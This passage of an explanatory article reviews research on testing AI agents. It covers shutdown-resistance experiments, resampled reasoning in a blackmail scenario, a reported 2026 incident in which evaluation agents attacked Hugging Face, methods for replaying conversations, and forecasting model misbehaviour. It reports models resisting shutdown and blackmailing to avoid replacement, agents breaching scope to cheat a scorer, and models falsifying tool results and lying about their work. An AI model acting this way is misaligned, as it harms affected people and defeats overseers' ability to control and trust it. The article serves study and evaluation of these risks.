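The 7% looks far worse than Palisade's 9 sabotages in 100 for the same model partly because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any other action as a failure, not only sabotage. Even saving the answers or looking around the file system first counted. They also changed two things between the second and third conditions. The new instructions gave a new order of priorities and told Gemini to keep using the command, because it had sometimes made no call at all, thinking this was how to accept the shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from telling it to keep using the command.

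The final condition is probably the best evidence against a general aim to survive. A model with that aim would still have a reason to resist after submitting its answers, but no model resisted. The result is equally consistent with unclear instructions and with pressure to finish.

Gemini's written reasoning also gives some support to the puzzle explanation. When Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of runs without a warning and 89% of runs with one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not report how often this happened when Gemini complied. If it was just as common in those runs, it would not explain the failures.

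Palisade's researchers, like DeepMind's, think that the models resisted mainly to complete the task, and that a survival drive is mostly a poor explanation. The two groups disagree about how far clear instructions solve the problem. Palisade's clarified prompts did not eliminate resistance, and its researchers say that DeepMind's wording did not eliminate it in every model they tried. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own in their environment. Instructions that look equally clear to a person can evidently have different effects on a model.

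A commenter on Palisade's post offers an explanation that would fit both sets of results. Developers train reasoning models on tasks graded by a program, and the models may act as if such a grader were always present. The commenter rewrote the prompt so that, after a shutdown notice, the model would earn points only if the shutdown happened. The best version worked well, but the commenter had adjusted it on the same two models it was meant to test.

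### When a clear instruction hides a weaker motive

Rajamanoharan and Nanda expected that threatening to wipe and replace the model would bring out a survival drive if it had one. But they added the threat to instructions that already produced 100% compliance, so a weak survival drive could have been present without changing the result.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Let $p$ be the chance of resistance and suppose that

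$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=t+s-c,$$

where $t$ is the pull of the unfinished task, $s$ is any wish to keep running and $c$ is the force of the instruction to accept shutdown. Set $t$ to 0 and compare a model with no wish to survive ($s=0$) with one that has some ($s=1$):

| | No wish to survive | Some wish to survive |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction ($c=0$) | 50% | 73% |
| Very clear instruction ($c=8$) | 0.03% | 0.09% |

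A tester would easily see the difference in 1,000 runs without the instruction, but either model could well show no resistance with it. A more sensitive test would add the threat to the version in which Gemini complied 84% of the time.

Palisade did something like this by warning models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again" after a shutdown. It reports that resistance rose substantially in every model it tested this way. This is consistent with an aim to survive, but Palisade thinks the models probably recognised such an unlikely situation as fiction, in which case they may have been playing the part of a threatened machine. The commenter who rewarded shutdown with points tried a similar warning and saw no clear increase. That prompt had reduced resistance the most, so a small increase may have been hard to see there too.

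### Does sensitivity to wording make a model safe?

The experiments show that wording was a cause of resistance in this scenario, but not what a model will do when nobody has thought to write the relevant instruction.

One critic of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's interpretation bases this objection on instrumental convergence, the idea that some steps, such as avoiding shutdown, help with almost any goal. A model may work out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and have some tendency to prevent the shutdown, but still comply because an explicit instruction outweighs that tendency. The instruction would then prevent one harmful step but leave the reasoning behind it intact, and in another situation that reasoning could lead to a step the instructions don't mention.

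One of the two researchers replied that the source of the goal matters. If a model resists shutdown only because a user gave it a task, developers may be able to control it by stating which instruction takes priority. The researcher predicts that this would fail on a model whose aim persists across tasks, which would be more dangerous. The critic thinks the difference matters less, because a model that finds a new reason to avoid shutdown in each session would cause much the same trouble.

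Another commenter proposed giving the model a goal through further training, then testing whether it resists a shutdown that conflicts with that goal. The DeepMind side expected stronger resistance in that case. Such a test would address the disputed question more directly than another change to the prompt, because the goal would remain when the instructions changed.

Palisade's researchers argue that with enough effort, a tester can find prompt wording that removes almost any behaviour, and often wording that produces it, so testers should report how many versions they tried. They say they found shutdown resistance on about their second attempt.

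These results may not extend to future systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that some future systems will resist it even when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe. Evidence for the first claim is not necessarily evidence for the second. The paper also notes that most of the results for twelve other models in Palisade's later study could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

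### Removing a thought that comes back

The shutdown studies changed what the model read, whereas Macar and colleagues changed what it wrote while reasoning about blackmail. In their scenario, the model faces replacement and knows that an executive, Kyle, is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times from each sentence. Another language model judged the outcomes.

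Suppose a model writes "My survival comes first". A tester can cut the reasoning just before that sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and keep the continuations that begin with a different thought. But the model may write the same idea again three sentences later. If it does so in 80 of 100 continuations, only 20 show what happens without the idea, and a true effect of 50 percentage points would be measured as 10.

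Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again each time a similar sentence appeared. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of interventions needed to keep its idea out. In all four models, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, fewer than any other kind of sentence needed.

To measure an idea's effect, the team compared the outcomes of runs where it never returned with the outcomes when the original sentence was present:

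$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of runs with outcome $x$ when the idea is absent, and $Q(x)$ is the share when the sentence is present. The result is zero if the shares are identical. For self-preservation statements, it was about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two equally likely outcomes, this would mean a shift of about two to four percentage points.

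Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle to make clear that the affair would come out, had a larger effect. This is not very surprising, because writing such a sentence is nearly the same as deciding to blackmail. Runs in which the model never forms such a plan may also differ in other ways, so this comparison isolates the plan's effect less well than a single controlled change would.

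A tester could also insert a new thought into the model's reasoning, such as a doubt about the plan. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other runs or models, had little effect on the rate of blackmail. When they instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail. So if a handwritten doubt changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that doubt doesn't matter, because a sentence that doesn't fit the model's reasoning may have little effect.

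Self-preservation statements had little effect, which shows that the models didn't depend on writing them down. The threat of replacement could still have influenced the rest of their reasoning. In another experiment, the team gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. They chose 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied increasingly long parts of them into prompts without the hint. As the copied parts got longer, the model gradually became more likely to give the hinted answer. The hint had affected many small choices in the reasoning, so deleting any one sentence would not have removed its influence.

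Changing the threat itself is a more direct test. A commenter on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* quotes Anthropic's original blackmail study, which removed the assigned goal and said that the model's replacement would have the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail, so a conflict with an assigned task can't be the whole explanation there, though it might be in the maths scenario. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a wish to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

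Palisade also cites Anthropic's finding that models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that they believed the situation was real. This counts against the idea that they were only playing along with a test. But the experiment did not assign which models held this belief, so something else may have affected both their belief and their behaviour.

A 2026 University of California study changed what models knew about other models. Fortune (2026) reports that models acted to protect others from shutdown more often when they knew that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be averse to harming other agents or may be copying human behaviour. But a model can't try to protect others it doesn't know about, so the increase is weak evidence about the motive. Replacing the other model with an equally useful ordinary program would better test whether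 it matters that the threatened system is another AI.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

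The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They asked a language model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Stated reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about, or access to, the program that scored the task | 97 |
| Solutions to the task or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
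| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could cheat it. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They also believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found the answer, although OpenAI had not set up such a check.

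Unclear instructions are a poor explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. The task told agents to use only one specified method, and many wrote that the attack was out of scope. The investigators searched a sample of the transcripts and found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

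That sentence contains two possible causes. To separate them, a tester could restore the agent's context just before the decision and resample with a solvable task, with the other agents' messages removed, and with both changes. Telling the agent that nobody would check its transcript would test the effect of its mistaken belief. Wijk and colleagues report no such reruns and instead infer the cause from what the agents wrote and did. The blackmail study gives reason to be careful with the motives agents state.

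The investigators also faced practical obstacles. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI withdrew after the incident. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still available, and the investigators used it to analyse the transcripts. They warn that its analyses often took the agents' point of view and may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. They had little time to check the labels by hand.

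The transcripts would also have been hard to replay. Most had small gaps, and none gave the time of each action. At least 7% contained tool results that the agents had falsified, although the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Each agent had been reading messages from hundreds of others, so recreating its situation would require restoring the board's contents at that moment.

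OpenAI published its own report the same day, but Wijk and colleagues had not seen it in advance and did not set out to verify its claims. Their investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. Investigators could not answer these questions by replaying the incident with the final model alone. If a developer had kept copies of the model from different stages of training, they could run each one from the same restored situation and see at which stage the model began to join the attack.

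## Does replay still work when users and environments respond or change?

Suppose a developer has rewritten the refund agent's instructions and replays an old conversation to check the new version. In the recording, the agent asked for the order number and the customer typed "4471". The new version instead asks whether the parcel arrived damaged, but the replay still returns "4471" as the customer's answer. If the agent asks again, it gets the customer's next recorded message, which might be thanks for finding the order.

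A mismatch becomes more likely as the conversation goes on. If each of the agent's replies has a chance $d$ of no longer fitting the customer's recorded answer, the recording still fits after $n$ turns with probability

$$(1-d)^n.$$

With $d=0.05$, this is about 60% after 10 turns and 36% after 20. The formula assumes the risk stays the same from turn to turn, which is probably too optimistic. Once the agent has read an answer that makes no sense, its next reply is likely to differ even more from the original.

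### Holding the agent to the recording

A tester can avoid the mismatch by restoring the recorded conversation after every turn. The agent answers one message, and the tester scores the answer, then replaces it with the recorded one before the next message. A refund agent that opens the wrong order at turn 3 therefore starts turn 4 with the right one. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of conversations in which models call functions, uses this method. It cautions that the method can inflate scores on later turns, because a model can copy the style of the correct earlier answers or learn from them which calls depend on which.

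*Tokengeist* (2026), which traces how earlier text influences a model's replies, follows the recording more loosely. The model rewrites the agent's turns, but the program reuses a recorded tool result only if the model makes the same call as before. The program draws up to eight candidate calls and keeps the first that matches. If none does, it keeps the recorded turn and marks it. In 16.4% to 20.2% of the agent's turns, every candidate was of the wrong type, such as a tool call where the original agent had asked a question. The program then had to tell the model which type to produce.

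These rules keep the conversation coherent but hide changes in the agent's behaviour. A repaired agent that usually refuses a refund would get eight chances to issue it, and the replay would keep the one attempt that matched the old failure.

Both methods suit questions about the agent's next action from a given point. To find out how a conversation would end, the tester needs a user who responds. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing programs that choose which model answers each message, has one track with 3,996 recorded conversations and another with a simulated user. It includes the simulated user because a reply that asks for clarification leads to different later messages than one that completes the task.

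### Recorded traffic and reactive traffic

Developers of self-driving cars have studied this problem with particular care. Many of them use nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, to test planners, the programs that choose a car's path. *NuPlan* (2021) sets three tasks:

- In the open-loop task, the planner proposes a path and the simulator compares it with the human driver's, but the proposal doesn't move the car.
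- In the non-reactive closed-loop task, the planner drives the test car while all other vehicles follow their recorded paths.
- In the reactive closed-loop task, the other vehicles respond to the test car.

Non-reactive simulation is therefore closed loop for the car's own position but open loop for the traffic around it.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that planners with high open-loop scores often drove badly. The scores run from 0 to 100:

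| Planner | Open loop | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score even though it receives only the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other vehicles. In one scene, it predicted a path in the lane the human had chosen, while IDM predicted one in a different lane and lost points for it. When the planners controlled the car, IDM stayed on the road. PDM-Open made a small error, planned its next move from the slightly wrong position, and eventually left the road. In the open-loop task, the recording would have put the car back on the human's path before each new prediction.

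Dauner and colleagues also raised an open-loop score without changing how the car drove. The simulator uses only the first two seconds of a planned path to steer the car, but the open-loop score covers eight seconds. They used PDM-Closed's rules for the first two seconds and added learned corrections to the rest. The open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, while both driving scores stayed the same.

Replaying recorded traffic introduces errors because the recorded vehicles don't react to the test car. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the test car a different path from the recorded one in 2,636 scenes and left the other vehicles on their recorded paths. At least one vehicle collided with the test car in 83.46% of scenes. The team chose scenes where other drivers would need to react, so the rate in ordinary driving would be lower. But a tester who counted these collisions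 against the planner would often be blaming it for collisions that a real driver would have prevented by braking.

### Reactive traffic can be wrong too

The reactive traffic in nuPlan originally followed the same kind of rules as the IDM planner. IDM stands for Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration like this:

$$\text{acceleration}=a\,\bigl[1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^2\bigr].$$

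Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the safety margin. The constants $a$ and $\delta$ set how hard the car accelerates and how early it eases off near its target speed. The car slows as the gap closes, but the formula has no term for a vehicle approaching from the side. An IDM car at a junction may therefore drive into another car's path when a human would give way.

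Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM traffic with a model that learned from recorded driving. It controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the test car, while the rest follow the recording. On a set of difficult scenes, this changed which planners looked best:

| Driver of the test car | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
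| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| The human's recorded path | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The last row is a check on the simulated traffic. The human driver got through these scenes in reality, so a low score for the same path suggests that something is wrong with the traffic. By this test, the learned traffic is much closer to the original situation. The planners' ranking also changed less on a random set of scenes, where PDM-Closed remained the best planner in both kinds of traffic.

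A planner may have an advantage when traffic behaves as its design or training assumes. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) raises this concern about the IDM planner in IDM traffic. Planners that imitate human driving could have the same advantage when a model trained on human driving controls the traffic. *CaRL* (2025) reports that imitation-trained planners do reasonably well in recorded traffic, which they were trained on, but have difficulty adapting to IDM traffic. In results from *MDG* (2025), Diffusion Planner's score fell from 89.87 in recorded traffic to 82.80 in IDM traffic, while PDM-Closed lost less than a point. A tester could run each planner in several kinds of traffic and trust a difference between planners more if it appears in all of them.

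### What a simulated user is given

A second language model can play the customer when a language-model agent is tested. In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and shop customer service, this model gets written instructions describing what the customer wants and any constraints. It writes the customer's messages, and the agent replies and changes the orders or bookings. A program then checks whether the final database matches the correct one and whether the agent gave the customer all the necessary information.

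A simulated user given only an instruction controls when it reveals each fact. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer supplies a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the test can't show whether the agent would have asked. The benchmark scores simulated users separately from agents, and its most common user failure hardly shows in the agent's score.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, give the simulator less freedom. Their user has a hidden description of the situation and a list of aims to pursue in order. After each reply from the agent, the simulator takes three steps:

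1. A language model reads the reply and notes what the agent did, what it asked and which constraints it violated.
2. Fixed rules choose the user's response, such as correcting the agent or supplying a missing fact.
3. A language model writes this response in the user's style.

In their tests, a simulator without these rules could drift from the scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time. The rules also let a tester see why the user responded as they did, which would be useful in a causal test. If the refund agent stops paying refunds after a change to its instructions, the tester can check whether the customer also behaved differently.

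To continue a recorded conversation with a simulated customer, the tester has to supply facts that the real customer never mentioned. For example, the log may not show whether the customer has a photograph of the broken parcel. If the new agent asks for one, the simulated customer's answer will be a guess, so the tester could run the conversation once with each answer and see whether the outcome changes.

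### How scores change with real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent, GPT-5.2, served all of them. The customers' messages differed in several ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
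|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with one of them. Success was below 63.6% with four models trained specifically to imitate users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

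Asking a simulator to behave more like a person may not help. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features of the simulator's messages became more humanlike, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale.

An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent in 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulated user between two tests could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the agent.

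Seshadri and colleagues also tested the agent with people, and it succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. This figure is not comparable with the 67.0% and 75.9% because the people did only 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, from zero to five. The average with the simulated user on these tasks was therefore 50% by design, and the overall drop with people was only about five points.

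The differences were larger at individual levels of success with the simulated user. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded in 39.0% of attempts with people. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with people. Part of this second difference may be due to how the team selected the tasks. The agent was probably unlucky on some of the tasks it failed five times in a row, and would have done better on them in new runs with any user.

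The success rate was also higher for White speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Testing with a single simulated customer can't reveal a gap like this.

Seshadri and colleagues examined who was at fault in 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people, where the user was more often at fault. A developer who replays failures only with simulated users may therefore conclude that the agent needs repair when customers are actually misunderstanding its questions.

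Testing an agent with and without a change on the same simulated user removes some of this bias, but not if the change depends on the user's cooperation. Suppose the developer makes the refund agent ask for a photograph before paying. Simulated customers might always send one, so the new rule would appear to stop wrong refunds without blocking valid ones. Some real customers with valid claims would give up. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

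### The user's history belongs to the scenario

An agent with memory can respond differently to the same request after earlier sessions. Suppose the refund agent saves notes on conversations that customers rated highly, and customers give high ratings when they get their money back. When a new complaint arrives, the agent looks up similar cases, finds that refunds went well, and may issue another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls this process memory misevolution. If a tester replays the complaint with an empty memory, the agent may not issue the refund.

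*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent on the same harmful requests with and without strategies drawn from its earlier work. With the strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate fell by 45%, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, was the same in both conditions.

Ordinary personal memories can have a similar effect. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that, in most categories, harmful requests succeeded more often with agents that remembered harmless facts about a user than with agents that had no memory. The effect was smallest for a memory system that stored abstract summaries, and larger for two systems that kept detailed accounts of past events. So a tester who restores the same facts in a different form may not reproduce the failure.

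Information about the user can also make an agent more cautious. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) kept agents' tasks the same and added a short user biography, with or without a mention of a mental health condition. On harmful tasks, agents with a biography tended to refuse more and complete less. The effect of mentioning the condition depended strongly on the task. A tester therefore can't assume which way a missing user profile will change the result.

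For the refund agent, a tester could run the same complaint with the original memory, with an empty memory, and with unrelated notes of about the same length. If the unrelated notes have the same effect as the original ones, the length of the context may matter more than its content. The tester should also record which notes the agent retrieved. Retrieval depends on the wording of the request, so a small edit to the customer's message may also change which notes the agent retrieves.

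Histories are harder to control if the agent builds them through live conversations. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests personal assistants over 99 sessions per simulated user, of which 94 are live. In the other five, the user changes a preference after something the assistant does. The researchers wrote these five sessions in advance and replayed them to every version of the assistant, so that all versions learned of the same change.

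They also made sure live conversations would reach the decision they wanted to test. The simulated user withholds information the assistant needs until a set step. The assistant can't finish the task without making the decision, however the conversation goes before then.

### When the agent has changed since the failure

Some agents change more than their notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) divides the state of such an agent at time $t$ into four parts, which one can write as

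$$\mathcal{A}_t=(\Theta_t,\mathcal{M}_t,\mathcal{T}_t,\mathcal{W}_t).$$

$\Theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{M}_t$ for its memory and context, $\mathcal{T}_t$ for its tools and skills, and $\mathcal{W}_t$ for its workflow, including how it divides work among several agents. An agent may, for example, write a new tool and reuse it months later.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly paid a refund in March and has kept learning since. If a developer replays the complaint in June and the agent refuses, the failure may be gone, but the developer doesn't know why. If nobody saved the March parameters, the developer can use the June agent to test how it handles the complaint now, but not to find out what caused the March refund.

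With saved copies, the developer can test combinations of old and new parts. If the March parameters still lead to a refund with the June memory, while the June parameters lead to a refusal with the March memory, the later training probably fixed the problem. Some combinations may not work, since a new model may be unable to use an old tool, so the developer should first check that each one can handle ordinary requests.

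Memory can also change an agent abruptly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that a specific incident in an agent's experience can trigger the problem, whereas the harm from retraining a model on its own experience builds up gradually. If the refund agent's developer saved a copy of its memory after each session, they can test the agent with each copy in turn to find the session after which wrong refunds became common. They could then delete that session's notes and test again, as testers of online learning programs could delete one learning cycle.

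If an agent learns from its replays, each continuation must also start from a fresh copy of the saved agent. Otherwise, earlier continuations will change the agent that later ones test.

### Records, simulations and live reruns

A tester can serve fixed records, simulate the responses or rerun the agent with real people and services:

| Source of responses | Realism | Repeatability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
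| Fixed record | High until the agent does something new, then poor | Responses are identical every time | No effect on real users or accounts |
| Simulation | Depends on how well the simulator matches real responses | Responses vary, but the tester can keep the simulator's model and settings the same | No direct effect, but an easy simulator can hide failures |
| Live rerun | Highest, although people and services may have changed since the failure | Low | The agent may move money, send messages or expose private data |

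A language model can also simulate the agent's tools, as in OpenAI's tool simulator. This avoids real payments, but the simulated tool may return an order that the shop's database could never contain.

Live reruns with the original customer are rarely possible because the customer remembers the first conversation and may already have the money. Zhou and colleagues instead recruited people to play customers, which gave the agent human replies without affecting real bookings. But people acting out a complaint may be more patient than someone who has actually lost money.

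A tester can combine all three. For the refund agent, the tester can replay the recorded conversation up to the decision, then have simulated customers continue it enough times to compare the old and new instructions. Recruited people can repeat some of these tests with a copy of the order database and a payment service that moves no money. If the new instructions reduce wrong refunds with simulated customers but not with people, the tester should look at what the people did differently before crediting the new instructions with the improvement.

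## How well does replaying real conversations predict deployment?

Suppose the shop wants to move its refund agent to a newer model. It needs to estimate how often the new model will misbehave with ordinary customers, perhaps in ways nobody has seen yet. It could take thousands of recent conversations, have the new model write the next reply in each, and count the bad replies.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried replaying real conversations to predict how ChatGPT would behave once deployed, a method they called deployment simulation. They work at OpenAI, so they could also check their forecasts against real conversations after each release.

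### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each message and everything before it as the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use a language model to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Use a language model with fixed instructions to grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
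5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate of some misbehaviour when model $X$ answers prefixes from conversations with model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the rate when $X$ is deployed. The method uses $r(X\to Y)$ to estimate $r(X)$.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 of which concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included lying about what a tool returned, claiming that unfinished work was done, and stating in written reasoning that the conversation was a test.

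### Will a problem become more or less common?

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave and covers nine of the harmful-content categories. Williams and colleagues compared it with deployment simulation on changes of at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, deployment simulation predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

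Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of its extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Without extremism, replay predicted 9 of 10 changes correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Counting small changes as well, the scores were 20 and 16 of 27. Replay's advantage is therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, although missing a rise that large is a serious weakness in a test.

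It is easier to predict whether a rate will rise or fall between two models than to predict the rate itself, because an error that affects both simulated rates equally cancels out when they are compared. Replay correctly predicted that hateful content would increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, although it underestimated both rates. The simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

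### How close were the predicted rates?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three releases. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was 1.5-fold, equivalent to predicting 15 or 6.67 cases per 100,000 when the true number is 10.

A high correlation is fairly easy to achieve here. Some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecast only has to separate the common ones from the rare ones. Assuming that every rate will stay where it was with the previous model would probably also produce a high correlation. Williams and colleagues therefore used that assumption as a baseline. Here are some of their results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies:

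| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, and the old rate would have been a much better guess.

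To compare the forecasts with the baseline, the team calculated a loss for each category. If $k$ of $N$ real replies are bad and the forecast rate is $p$, the loss is

$$L(p)=-\left[\frac{k}{N}\log p+\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\log(1-p)\right].$$

The loss is lowest when $p$ equals the observed rate. In 11 of 20 categories, the forecasts had a lower loss than the baseline, which assumed that nothing would change, but their average loss was slightly higher, so the study found no overall gain.

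This average depends heavily on the common categories. The 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts adds about 40 times as much loss as a 3.5-fold error on extremism, because fabricated facts are much more frequent. Without calculator hacking, the simulation and the baseline would have scored nearly the same.

Deployment simulation had a smaller error than the baseline, which predicts no change, in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9 (Williams et al.). A developer can't know before a release which categories will change that much. The comparison also favours the simulation, because the baseline is bound to do badly where the change was large.

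The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone had looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team found and corrected two errors in the registered baselines, which made both comparisons less favourable to its method. With the corrected figures, deployment simulation predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories. If the method had no advantage, a result this favourable would occur by chance about 5% of the time. For the March forecasts, the figure was 13%. Williams and colleagues say that the corrected result should not count as confirmation.

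### Finding a new kind of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the team later ran its automated search on a simulation of that release, the search found the behaviour, so running it before the release could have alerted OpenAI. Calculator hacking is the only new kind of misalignment that the team knows of in these conversations, and it was fairly common, so it is limited evidence of how well the search would find other kinds.

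For GPT-5.4, the search found no new behaviours in about 700,000 real conversations. The team calculates that it would probably have detected any new behaviour that occurred about three or more times per 100,000 replies. This assumes that the search detects every behaviour that appears ten or more times, and that there are at most ten new kinds of behaviour.

### Old prefixes or a faulty simulation?

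A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation differs from the real service. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these errors by having it answer prefixes from its own conversations:

| Rates compared | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.4 prefixes, and GPT-5.4 in real use | The environment |
| GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2 prefixes, and GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.4 prefixes | The prefixes |
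| GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2 prefixes, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Both |

The first comparison works like a placebo. The model and the conversations are the same, so a difference beyond chance must come from the procedure. The two errors multiply:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}.$$

If the environment halves a rate and the older prefixes double it, the forecast is exactly right by accident.

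The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from the live service, which it has since corrected. Tools may also have contributed, because a web search can return different results a few weeks later.

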